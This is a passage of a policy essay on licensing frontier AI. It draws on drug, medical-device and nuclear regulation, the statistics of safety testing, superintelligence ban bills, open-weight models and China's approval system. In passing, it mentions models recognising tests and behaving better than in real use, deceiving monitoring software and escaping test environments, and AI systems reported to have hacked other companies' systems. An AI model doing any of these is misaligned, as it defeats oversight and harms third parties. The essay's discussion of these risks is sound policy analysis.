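A release licence delays sales, but the company can still train the model and use it internally. Suppose that $2 billion of the model's $10 billion value comes from internal use, which can begin at once without approval. The longest delay the company could accept then rises from about nine months to 16. If internal use alone were worth more than $3.1 billion, the company would train the model even knowing that it would be refused a licence.

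Internal use of AI is already very valuable to developers. OpenAI asked its researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

The benefit to a whole company is harder to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure it, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use.

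Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of the speed-up. But even a modest gain would help a company racing to build its next model.

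A strict release licence would probably stop less development than its critics fear or some of its supporters want, because companies might keep their best models for internal use. The public would then lose access to those models, but the danger of an accident during internal use, as in the Hugging Face breach, would remain.

A development licence closes this gap, and it would also stop more projects if the authority refused everyone. For a company with uncertain prospects, though, it can be the less discouraging of the two, because a refusal comes before the company has spent the $3 billion. The condition for going ahead becomes

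p × (V × 2^(−T/h) − K) > C

With a 50% chance of approval, the company could bear a wait of almost ten months for a development licence, but only about four for a release licence. This comparison assumes that a month lost before training matters as much as a month lost afterwards, which is only roughly right. A company that starts training later can use newer methods, but chips it has already paid for may sit idle.

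Before training, an authority would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed licensing proposal based on aircraft certification, therefore requires two approvals. The developer first gets permission to train by submitting its plans and its forecasts of what the model will be able to do. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment and the developer proposes an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator decides whether to allow deployment. Agreeing on the tests during training would shorten the wait for the second approval, but the developer could still be refused after spending most of its money. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use among its main enforcement problems and the burden on American innovation as another challenge.

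### New drugs after 1962

Drug regulation provides the best-known evidence on how much innovation a licence can deter. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it as unsafe within 180 days. That year, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe, Congress removed the time limit, so a new drug stayed off the market until the FDA approved it. Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA power over clinical trials.

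Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after 1962. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a formula that no one had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened under the old law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the new law. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the law had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

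Peltzman found that, with fewer drugs available, patients lost much more from the absence of good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones. The net cost was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10% on drug purchases.

According to a 1977 essay carried by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, such studies got an "exceedingly chilly reception" from the policy community. The FDA argued that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. The British figures count against that explanation, because a shortage of easy discoveries would have affected chemists in both countries.

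Peltzman's estimate has other weaknesses. His model used 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, a drop attributed in the model to ordinary market cycles. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. The law very likely caused a large part of the later decline, but the data are too limited to show that it caused all of it.

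The most important omission for AI is safety. Peltzman weighed the benefits of effective drugs against money wasted on ineffective ones, and left the prevention of harm to a separate study. Supporters of AI licensing mainly want to prevent catastrophes, so the 5 to 10% figure is of little help in judging whether an AI licence would be worthwhile.

Much of the burden on drug companies came from producing evidence, not just from waiting for the FDA to review it. Another Cato Institute publication estimates that by 1976 a new drug cost $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development times had risen from a couple of years to most of a decade.

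Congress addressed the delays in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting review deadlines. Approval times roughly halved over the following decade. Approvals of new drugs peaked at 53 in 1996, as the FDA cleared its backlog, but fell to 17 in 2002. Faster reviews got finished drugs to patients sooner, but they did not produce a lasting increase in approvals, at least in those years, because companies still had to run the trials. The deadlines may also have reduced safety. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

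Drug approval is most like AI licensing in its legal default, since most of the AI licences in the American debate would also make a developer wait for approval. The comparison is weaker on the cost of evidence, because a drug trial has to follow patients for months or years, whereas a laboratory can run many tests on an AI model in days. But the comparison probably understates the harm from waiting. The FDA now aims to decide on an ordinary new drug in ten months and on a priority one in six. In the worked example, the AI company would lose about $0.3 billion if it waited ten months and make $1.4 billion if it waited six.

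Peltzman also noticed that American rules affected foreign companies. Most new British drugs came from firms with large American sales, so the rules discouraged firms from developing some drugs for either market. A large country's release licence can therefore also slow developers in rival countries who want to sell in its market.

### First-of-a-kind medical devices

Evidence from medical devices bears more directly on uncertainty. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device through FDA approval with the companies that followed. An earlier version of the paper describes the data as approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first companies spent 34% longer in review, or 7.2 months. A delay of that length added more than 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

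Stern found that pioneers' longer waits had little to do with the novelty of their technology. Review times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA issued guidance for nine kinds of device, later applicants got through review about 40%, or 6.1 months, faster. The first applicant apparently waits while the agency works out what to ask for, and later applicants benefit.

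Small firms were less likely than large ones to be pioneers, which fits the idea that uncertain waits deter companies with little money to spare, though small firms may avoid pioneering devices for other reasons. The data cover only approved devices, so they leave out those that companies abandoned or never began.

This finding applies well to frontier AI, where each new model may have abilities that no one has yet designed a test for. The developer with the most capable model would often be the pioneer, and would wait longest unless the authority published its tests in advance. Delay would also cost the developer much more. The earlier version of Stern's paper estimated that a device delayed by 7.2 months lost about 8% of its lifetime revenue, while the AI model in the worked example would lose more than half its value.

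Governments can compensate for delay in some industries by extending patents. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the European market by about 13%. Longer patents would do little for an AI developer, because its model loses value when a rival builds a better one, and a patent on the old model would not prevent that.

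Other studies of medical devices reach different conclusions about whether strict approval is worthwhile. Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for particular kinds of device. Innovation and market entry increased, especially among smaller and less experienced firms, with no increase in severe adverse events. But these were established devices such as soft contact lenses, whose risks doctors already understood.

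Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the EU, which then required much less testing. According to an LSE blog, European doctors could choose from 39 coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, while American doctors had 11. Stents sold in both places reached Europe almost a year earlier. Grennan and Town still estimated that American policy was about as good as it could be, because doctors learned so much from the extra trials, and that Europe would have gained from more testing. A licence can therefore deter many products and still leave users better off if they cannot judge quality themselves. Buyers of AI can try a model in an afternoon but cannot easily tell whether it would help someone make a weapon.

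### Nuclear power after 1975

Critics of licensing often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing in January 1975. No reactor ordered after that date produced commercial power until July 2023, when the third unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened. Utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

The NRC approved reactors in its early years. In 1976, for example, it gave the Palo Verde plant in Arizona its construction permits, and all three units now operate. New reactor orders collapsed too early for the NRC to be the main cause. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the 1973 oil shock it grew at less than half that rate. Utilities had more power stations on order than they needed, and they cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones.

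Regulation still made the plants under construction more expensive. It had been tightening since 1971, when a court required the NRC's predecessor to review each plant's environmental effects properly. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC stopped granting operating licences for about a year and ordered changes to partly built reactors. Many plants took more than ten years to finish.

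High interest rates made regulatory delays more expensive. Utilities pay for a reactor years before it earns anything, and in the early 1980s they were borrowing at around 15%. At that rate a debt doubles in five years, whereas at 5% it grows by only 28%. The same delay therefore cost far more in 1981 than it would have in 1965, and the extra cost can't be divided cleanly between regulation and interest rates.

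The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island is the clearest case of licensing keeping a finished plant from operating. Under the rules of the time, a utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to operate it. Shoreham's owner had largely completed the plant by the mid-1980s, at an eventual cost of nearly $6 billion. But after the Three Mile Island accident an operator also needed an emergency plan, and the county and the state refused to take part in one because they did not believe residents could be evacuated. The NRC granted a full licence in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never sold power commercially.

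The NRC introduced a combined licence in 1989 to let companies settle most safety questions before building. The owners of Vogtle and of V.C. Summer, a project in South Carolina, applied for one in 2008 and received it in 2012. Vogtle's owners finished about seven years late and spent more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion. Summer's owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The worst losses came from construction rather than licensing. Both projects used a new reactor design and builders with little recent experience, and the designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt.

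Nuclear power is therefore weak evidence that a licence alone can end an industry. AI developers have no shortage of demand, and they do not take a decade to build a model. However, a reactor can run for 40 years or more, so its owner pays interest during a delay but keeps most of the reactor's value. For an AI model that loses half its value every six months, a year's delay costs as much as paying 300% interest. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That would be fast for a reactor, but the same wait would leave the AI model in this example with one eighth of its value.

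Shoreham is a closer parallel to AI licensing. Its owner committed billions of dollars before the authorities had decided whether it could operate, and a release licence would put an AI company in the same position. The combined licence moved most of that decision ahead of the spending. An AI regulator could settle part of its decision early by publishing its tests before training starts, but it could not promise that a model would pass, because neither it nor the developer would know exactly what the model could do until it was trained.

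## Conditions that some or all developers cannot meet

Publishing a test in advance helps only the developers that can pass it. Some researchers want AI companies to meet safety standards that no company can meet today. Requiring developers to be able to switch a model off after release would rule out any developer that lets people download its model. A condition that a large company meets easily can cost a small company more than it earns.

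### Safety cases and numerical risk limits

Many proposals for strict licensing would require the developer to submit a safety case. The British nuclear industry introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on using safety cases for frontier AI. The standard definition, from the UK Ministry of Defence, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

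*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so a developer must show that its system is safe enough, not merely that it ran the recommended tests or followed a design standard. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, which for an AI model might include who can use it and what other software it can control. A safety case makes the developer responsible for identifying dangers, whereas a checklist requires the regulator to think of them all in advance. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), high-risk industries with mature risk management already put the burden of proof on the developer.

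Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wants "safe enough" to be defined by a number. According to Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, he would require developers to show that the risk of losing control of their system is below a fixed limit. He argues that society accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year and might accept a one-in-100-million chance that AI causes human extinction. Some chief executives of AI companies put the chance of extinction closer to one in ten.

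Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that Russell said in February 2026 that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That ratio follows if the acceptable risk is one in 100 million and the actual risk is between 10% and 50%. But the estimates of actual risk are guesses by executives and engineers, and they concern the whole future of AI, whereas a nuclear limit covers one plant for one year. The ratio therefore shows how worried some insiders are, but it can't be used to measure how far any particular model falls short.

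### Why testing cannot establish a very low risk

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time it attempts a task, and a tester runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that the tester can't rule out is given by

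(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To support a limit of one in a million, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. A limit of one in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a failure.

A large developer could manage three million trials. If each one took an AI agent an hour, 10,000 copies running at once would finish in under two weeks. But the formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. A catastrophe would probably require an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a skilled attacker who works on the model for months, or an agent with access to a system that no tester thought to include. If all three million trials leave out this combination, the developer learns nothing about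 it. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. And since testers cannot let a real catastrophe happen, they have to look for warning signs, such as an attempt by the model to copy itself, and somebody has to guess how often those signs would lead to disaster.

What the limit applies to also matters. If users give a model a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million tasks means a thousand failures a day. If the limit instead applies to everything the model does in a year, one trial is a year of full deployment, and the tester would need three million years.

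Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident without running three million years of reactor trials. They break the accident down into the failures of separate parts, measure how often each part fails, and multiply those rates. Suppose an AI catastrophe can happen only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to support the one-in-100 figure for each safeguard.

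AI safeguards may well not fail independently. A model clever enough to deceive the software that monitors it may also be clever enough to break out of its test environment, so the same ability would defeat both safeguards. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate subcommittee, Russell wrote that nuclear regulators can require a standard design with known safety properties, but that nobody understands AI systems well enough to specify one for AI.

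A mathematical proof can show that a program never does a certain thing, whatever its input, so it would make trials unnecessary. Russell and eight co-authors call formal proof the gold standard in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). But a proof needs an exact statement of what the program must not do. The same article concedes that even a rule against helping people build weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge.

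The developer of a weak model can more easily meet a strict risk limit, since it can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for that. That argument gets harder to make as models improve, so the limit would stop the most capable models first. Supporters of licensing want this outcome, and it is why critics call such a limit a ban on progress.

### Whether an impossible standard is a ban

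Critics object that if officials literally enforced a law requiring developers to prove their models safe, it would halt frontier AI development as completely as an explicit ban. If officials accepted extensive documentation in place of proof, the law would mainly shut out companies without a compliance department and might do little for safety.

Russell answered the first half of this objection in his 2023 testimony. For nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches, he wrote, providers must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." On this view, if no developer can meet a standard, the problem is with the technology rather than the rule. He made the same argument to NDTV in September 2026, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He said that merely slowing down was the wrong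 idea and that he wanted "a barrier across the track" that a developer could pass only by demonstrating the necessary safety properties.

Russell is right that a standard can be reasonable even if nobody meets it. No regulator would certify an unsafe aeroplane just because every rival design was unsafe too. But his reply defends the rule and doesn't show that it isn't a ban. While no applicant can qualify for a licence, the requirement is a de facto ban, however good the reasons for it. Its advantage over an open prohibition is that a developer can end it by solving the safety problem.

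The reply also assumes that the standard measures the right thing. Russell admitted in the same testimony that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that posed an existential risk. Any rule legislators adopt without one will stop some harmless models, allow some dangerous ones, or both. Legislators also choose the numerical limit. A limit of one in 1,000 would require 3,000 clean trials, while one in a million would require 3 million. A developer that met the first limit but not the second could fairly attribute its failure to the choice of limit as well as to its technology.

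Russell's 2023 proposal to Congress was more modest. It contained basic requirements that he described as necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, a system must not copy itself or break into other computers, and its provider must be able to shut down every copy. A system that broke these rules would come off the market. Even these requirements might have stopped some leading companies this year. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

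In *AI #179 Part 2*, the AI news blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the July version of the FRONTIER Act did not require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. That version therefore avoided setting a risk standard that developers could not meet.

### Two proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners have asked for an explicit prohibition that would end once certain conditions were met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signatories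 included Russell and two other prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces a comment in which Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This description is hard to accept, because a company with a flawless safety case would still have to wait for public support. The statement also names nobody to judge whether scientists agree, whereas a licence applicant can submit evidence and expect a decision. Public support might follow if scientists agreed. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable.

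Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on September 3, 2026, a superintelligent system would remain illegal even if its developer could show that it was safe, unless Congress changed the law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

For other advanced AI, the bill combines a temporary ban with a licence. Development would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The length of the pause would depend on how fast the government could set up a cabinet department. Some violations would carry up to 20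 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The first definition might therefore have outlawed a product already on sale. By September 23, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*,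 the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three of these: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. If read broadly, this provision might matter more than the ban on superintelligence, because it could cover most models in use. Any chatbot that can write convincing lies for a fictional character has some capacity to deceive. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which suggests a narrower reading, but a regulator would then have to decide which kinds of deception counted.

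The bill had little chance of passing in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Its sponsors said it should be a priority if Democrats won back both chambers. Democrats did so in November, but the president, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could still veto the bill.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models pose a different difficulty because developers lose control of them upon release. Users can remove a model's safeguards, run it on their own computers where nobody can monitor them, and pass on copies. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old one. Russell warned in November 2026 that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to handing weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026).

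Several ordinary licence conditions are impossible for an open-weight developer to meet. It cannot monitor users, and it cannot shut down every copy, which Russell's 2023 proposal would have required. A safety case is also harder to write. The developer of a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, can limit its argument to approved customers with the safeguards switched on. An open-weight developer has to show that the model is safe no matter who uses it, even after people who want to misuse it have removed the safeguards and trained it further.

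A regulator can also approve a hosted model in stages, starting with a few thousand users and widening access as evidence builds. The early users in effect carry out millions of realistic trials while the developer can still switch the model off. Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, so the regulator must judge all the risk beforehand, when the evidence is weakest.

The common complaint that licensing "kills open source" is correct about a licence that requires every developer to keep control of its model. Such a licence would ban open-weight releases even if it did not mention them. Developers could still sell access to a hosted version, but that is a poor substitute for some users, such as a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company, or a researcher who needs to examine a model's internal workings.

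The complaint fits recent American bills much less well. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to models that a company hosts, and Mowshowitz describes open-weight models as exempt from it "three times over". The FRONTIER Act would impose its heaviest duties only on companies with very large revenues and AI budgets. Those duties would apply to companies such as Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been promoting open models in Washington, but not to a university laboratory or a typical start-up.

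Opponents of these bills reply that officials could later change the definitions. Mowshowitz mentions an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act which accepted that it would not kill open source but rejected the bill because the regulator could move the thresholds. That fear was misplaced for the compute threshold, which the July text let the regulator raise but not lower. Open-weight developers have more reason to worry about the Kill Switch Act, because they could not comply if Congress extended it to them. Mowshowitz answers that the bill changes nothing, because a government that wanted a de facto ban on open weights already has other ways to impose one. But a new statute could give officials a clearer power than their existing ones, which they would have to interpret broadly to impose a ban.

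Mowshowitz's main reply is that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks if, as opponents want, it lets anyone publish any open-weight model, whatever the government concludes about that model. If a model is dangerous enough to need a licence when a company hosts it, it is at least as dangerous when anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards. He also complains that some opponents would call even a bill that put no restrictions on open models an attack on open source.

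The logic is sound for models that could cause a catastrophe, but it does not establish how many open-weight models could. A defender of open weights can also argue that licensing one model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable foreign one. The regulator could address the first point by removing a model's safeguards, training it further as an attacker might, and measuring what it could then do. A model that was still harmless could be licensed without monitoring or recall conditions. But as open-weight models improve, fewer of the best ones are likely to pass, so even a fair test could become a ban on open-weight models at the frontier.

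Russell has suggested controlling the hardware instead, by building AI chips with a security lock that users cannot remove. The lock might limit what people could run even after the weights had spread, but it would not affect chips already in use.

### The same bill for a large and a small firm

Some conditions are within every developer's ability, but some developers cannot afford to meet them. Suppose a licence costs a company of any size $10 million a year in staff, testing and audits, and two firms each have a 20% profit margin before paying it.

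| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $25 million |
| Profit before compliance | $4 billion | $5 million |
| Compliance bill | $10 million | $10 million |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 40% |
| Profit after compliance | $3.99 billion | −$5 million |

The cost would barely affect the large firm, but the small one would have to find outside money, sell itself or stop. With these figures, a firm needs $50 million in revenue to break even. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty also starts at that revenue, but it exempts developers with small AI budgets. For the developers it covers, a cost of $10 million a year would be at most 3% of their AI spending.

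A licence need not be this expensive. Russell's 2023 testimony pointed out that an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, and that around 50,000 new restaurants still open each year. But unlike a small AI developer who had to make a safety case, a restaurant owner knows what the inspector will look for and can copy restaurants that have passed.

### Whether licensing protects the leading companies

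In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They expected this to make some risks worse. If thousands of applications depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens job applicants with the same model, a person it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots may talk about and have more influence over the politicians who regulate them. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate advanced models instead.

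Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, came to a similar view from running a licensing system. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. Congress intended broadcast licences partly to promote competition and a diversity of voices. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Wheeler writes that the industry gradually got those obligations weakened or removed, and that the licences came to protect their holders' business. He favours a new agency that would set standards for everyone who offers AI, rather than issue licences to a few.

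Spectrum licensing is an imperfect comparison because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering. A broadcast licence therefore has to exclude rivals, whereas an AI authority could license every developer that qualified. Wheeler's warning that licence holders will lobby to soften their obligations still applies to AI, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. The same licence could hardly both enrich and ruin those companies, so the two objections must be about licences of very different strictness.

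Supporters of licensing respond to the charge that it favours incumbents by proposing thresholds that exempt small developers. ControlAI, a campaign group, for example, proposes requiring a licence only for training above 10^25 operations. The number of developers exempted depends on the price of computation. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^25 operations would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. At 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the cost would be about $140 million, and far fewer companies would need to comply.

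Kapoor and Narayanan's other argument, that nobody could enforce a licence for long, also rests on falling costs. Malicious developers would not apply for one, so the government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, and watch more of them as training got cheaper. They note that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Their other example was Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. They put its cost at less than $1 million. At the rental prices they quote, it would be about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, though bulk buyers usually pay less. They concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

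That estimate may be fair, but the delay could still be worthwhile. At the rate of decline they give for image recognition, the cost of a $100 million training run would take about eight and a half years to fall to $1 million, though costs have probably fallen faster for language models. A few years might be enough for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model could exploit, or for governments to prepare for new biological weapons. Leading developers also keep spending more on each generation of models, so licensing could still cover the newest and least understood models even as older capabilities became cheap.

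A compute threshold cannot resolve both of Kapoor and Narayanan's objections to licensing, that it favors incumbents and that it would not control dangerous models once they are cheap to train. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers, which strengthens the first objection. If the authority raises the threshold to exempt these developers, it also exempts anyone who can by then train a dangerous model for a few million dollars.

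## China's approval system for AI services

China has required approval for public generative AI services since August 2023, which provides three years of evidence on how such a requirement affects an industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and chief online censor, runs the system. Officially, a company only "files" its service with the CAC, and scholars disagree about whether filing is in effect a licence.

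### From a register of algorithms to tests of chatbots

The system began in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video in a feed. The rules covered services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning those that could sway public opinion or get many people to act together. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a review of the legal texts by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, a company had to report the algorithm's type, its use and the company's own assessment of it within ten working days of starting the service. Companies could launch before reporting, so this was registration rather than licensing.

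A second set of rules, in force from January 2023, applied the same duties to "deep synthesis", which means using AI to generate text, images, voices and video. These rules also required watermarks on AI-generated content, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024). The rules distinguished companies that serve the public from companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu does both, so it filed its ERNIE model twice.

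The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in the summer of 2023. Article 17 required providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, so the written requirements changed little. But Bit Wise found that officials also set up a second, much stricter filing procedure. The Interim Measures do not describe this procedure, and the CAC has no official name for it. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

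Companies still need both filings. The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). The government has also kept adding rules for particular products. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions that simulate human relationships, which a University of Cologne blog describes as the first national rules of their kind anywhere.

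### How a model gets through

The stricter filing generally applies to chatbots and image generators that the public can use through an app, website or programming interface (API). Officials sometimes extend it to products meant only for businesses. The Interim Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train and run a model internally without approval.

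Bit Wise reconstructed the approval process from interviews with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company normally begins with the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. If the product is open to the public, officials then ask for the second filing. The company submits records of its own safety tests and creates accounts through which the provincial office can question the model before launch. Some of the lawyers said the CAC had contracted this testing out to other organisations. If the testers dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

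The CAC does not publish its test questions, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that its testers look mainly at content. The Interim Measures require a chatbot's output to reflect "core socialist values". A technical standard from February 2024 called for companies to test their own models using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

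A competent developer can meet these figures. A model that gave an unacceptable answer to one question in 20 would pass the first test, whereas showing that a model meets Russell's proposed limits on catastrophic risk would take millions of trials without a failure. A developer can also filter and retrain a finished model to pass a content test while keeping most of its capabilities.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision, and officials can withhold acceptance and ask for more changes without formally refusing. The earliest approvals came fairly quickly. The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023, about four months after the Measures took effect. But in 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed at first without a clear explanation, and that approval took months.

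Companies that build on someone else's model have an easier route. If an application calls a model that has already completed its filing, the developer only has to register the application with the local CAC office. The product must then display the model's name and its filing number or launch number.

### The dispute over registration and licensing

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that lawyers had seen many AI firms "merely required to register" their security assessments with local offices instead of obtaining a licence. By contrast, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

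The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots. Officials test the model before launch, and the company cannot properly launch until they accept the filing, so the procedure works as a release licence. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and applications built on an already approved model. Sheehan and Zhang may therefore disagree partly because they are looking at different products.

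The evidence is thin, however. Bit Wise interviewed a handful of lawyers between April and June 2024. Some of them contradicted one another, and the procedures they described kept changing. Sheehan also commented on a draft of the article. By October 2026, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), listed "a licencing regime" as fact among the burdens on Chinese AI companies.

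In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and do more to help the industry, by conveying information and coordinating those involved. This argument holds whether or not the approval system is called licensing, since a government that grants licences readily can also use them to inform and coordinate an industry.

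Police inspections in 2026 support what Zhang says about weak protection. Inspectors found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60% of the companies they visited that had registered models, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). More than 200 AI services had not implemented the national cybersecurity scheme. Most operators had concentrated their security staff and money on preventing inappropriate answers, which the CAC's testers look for.

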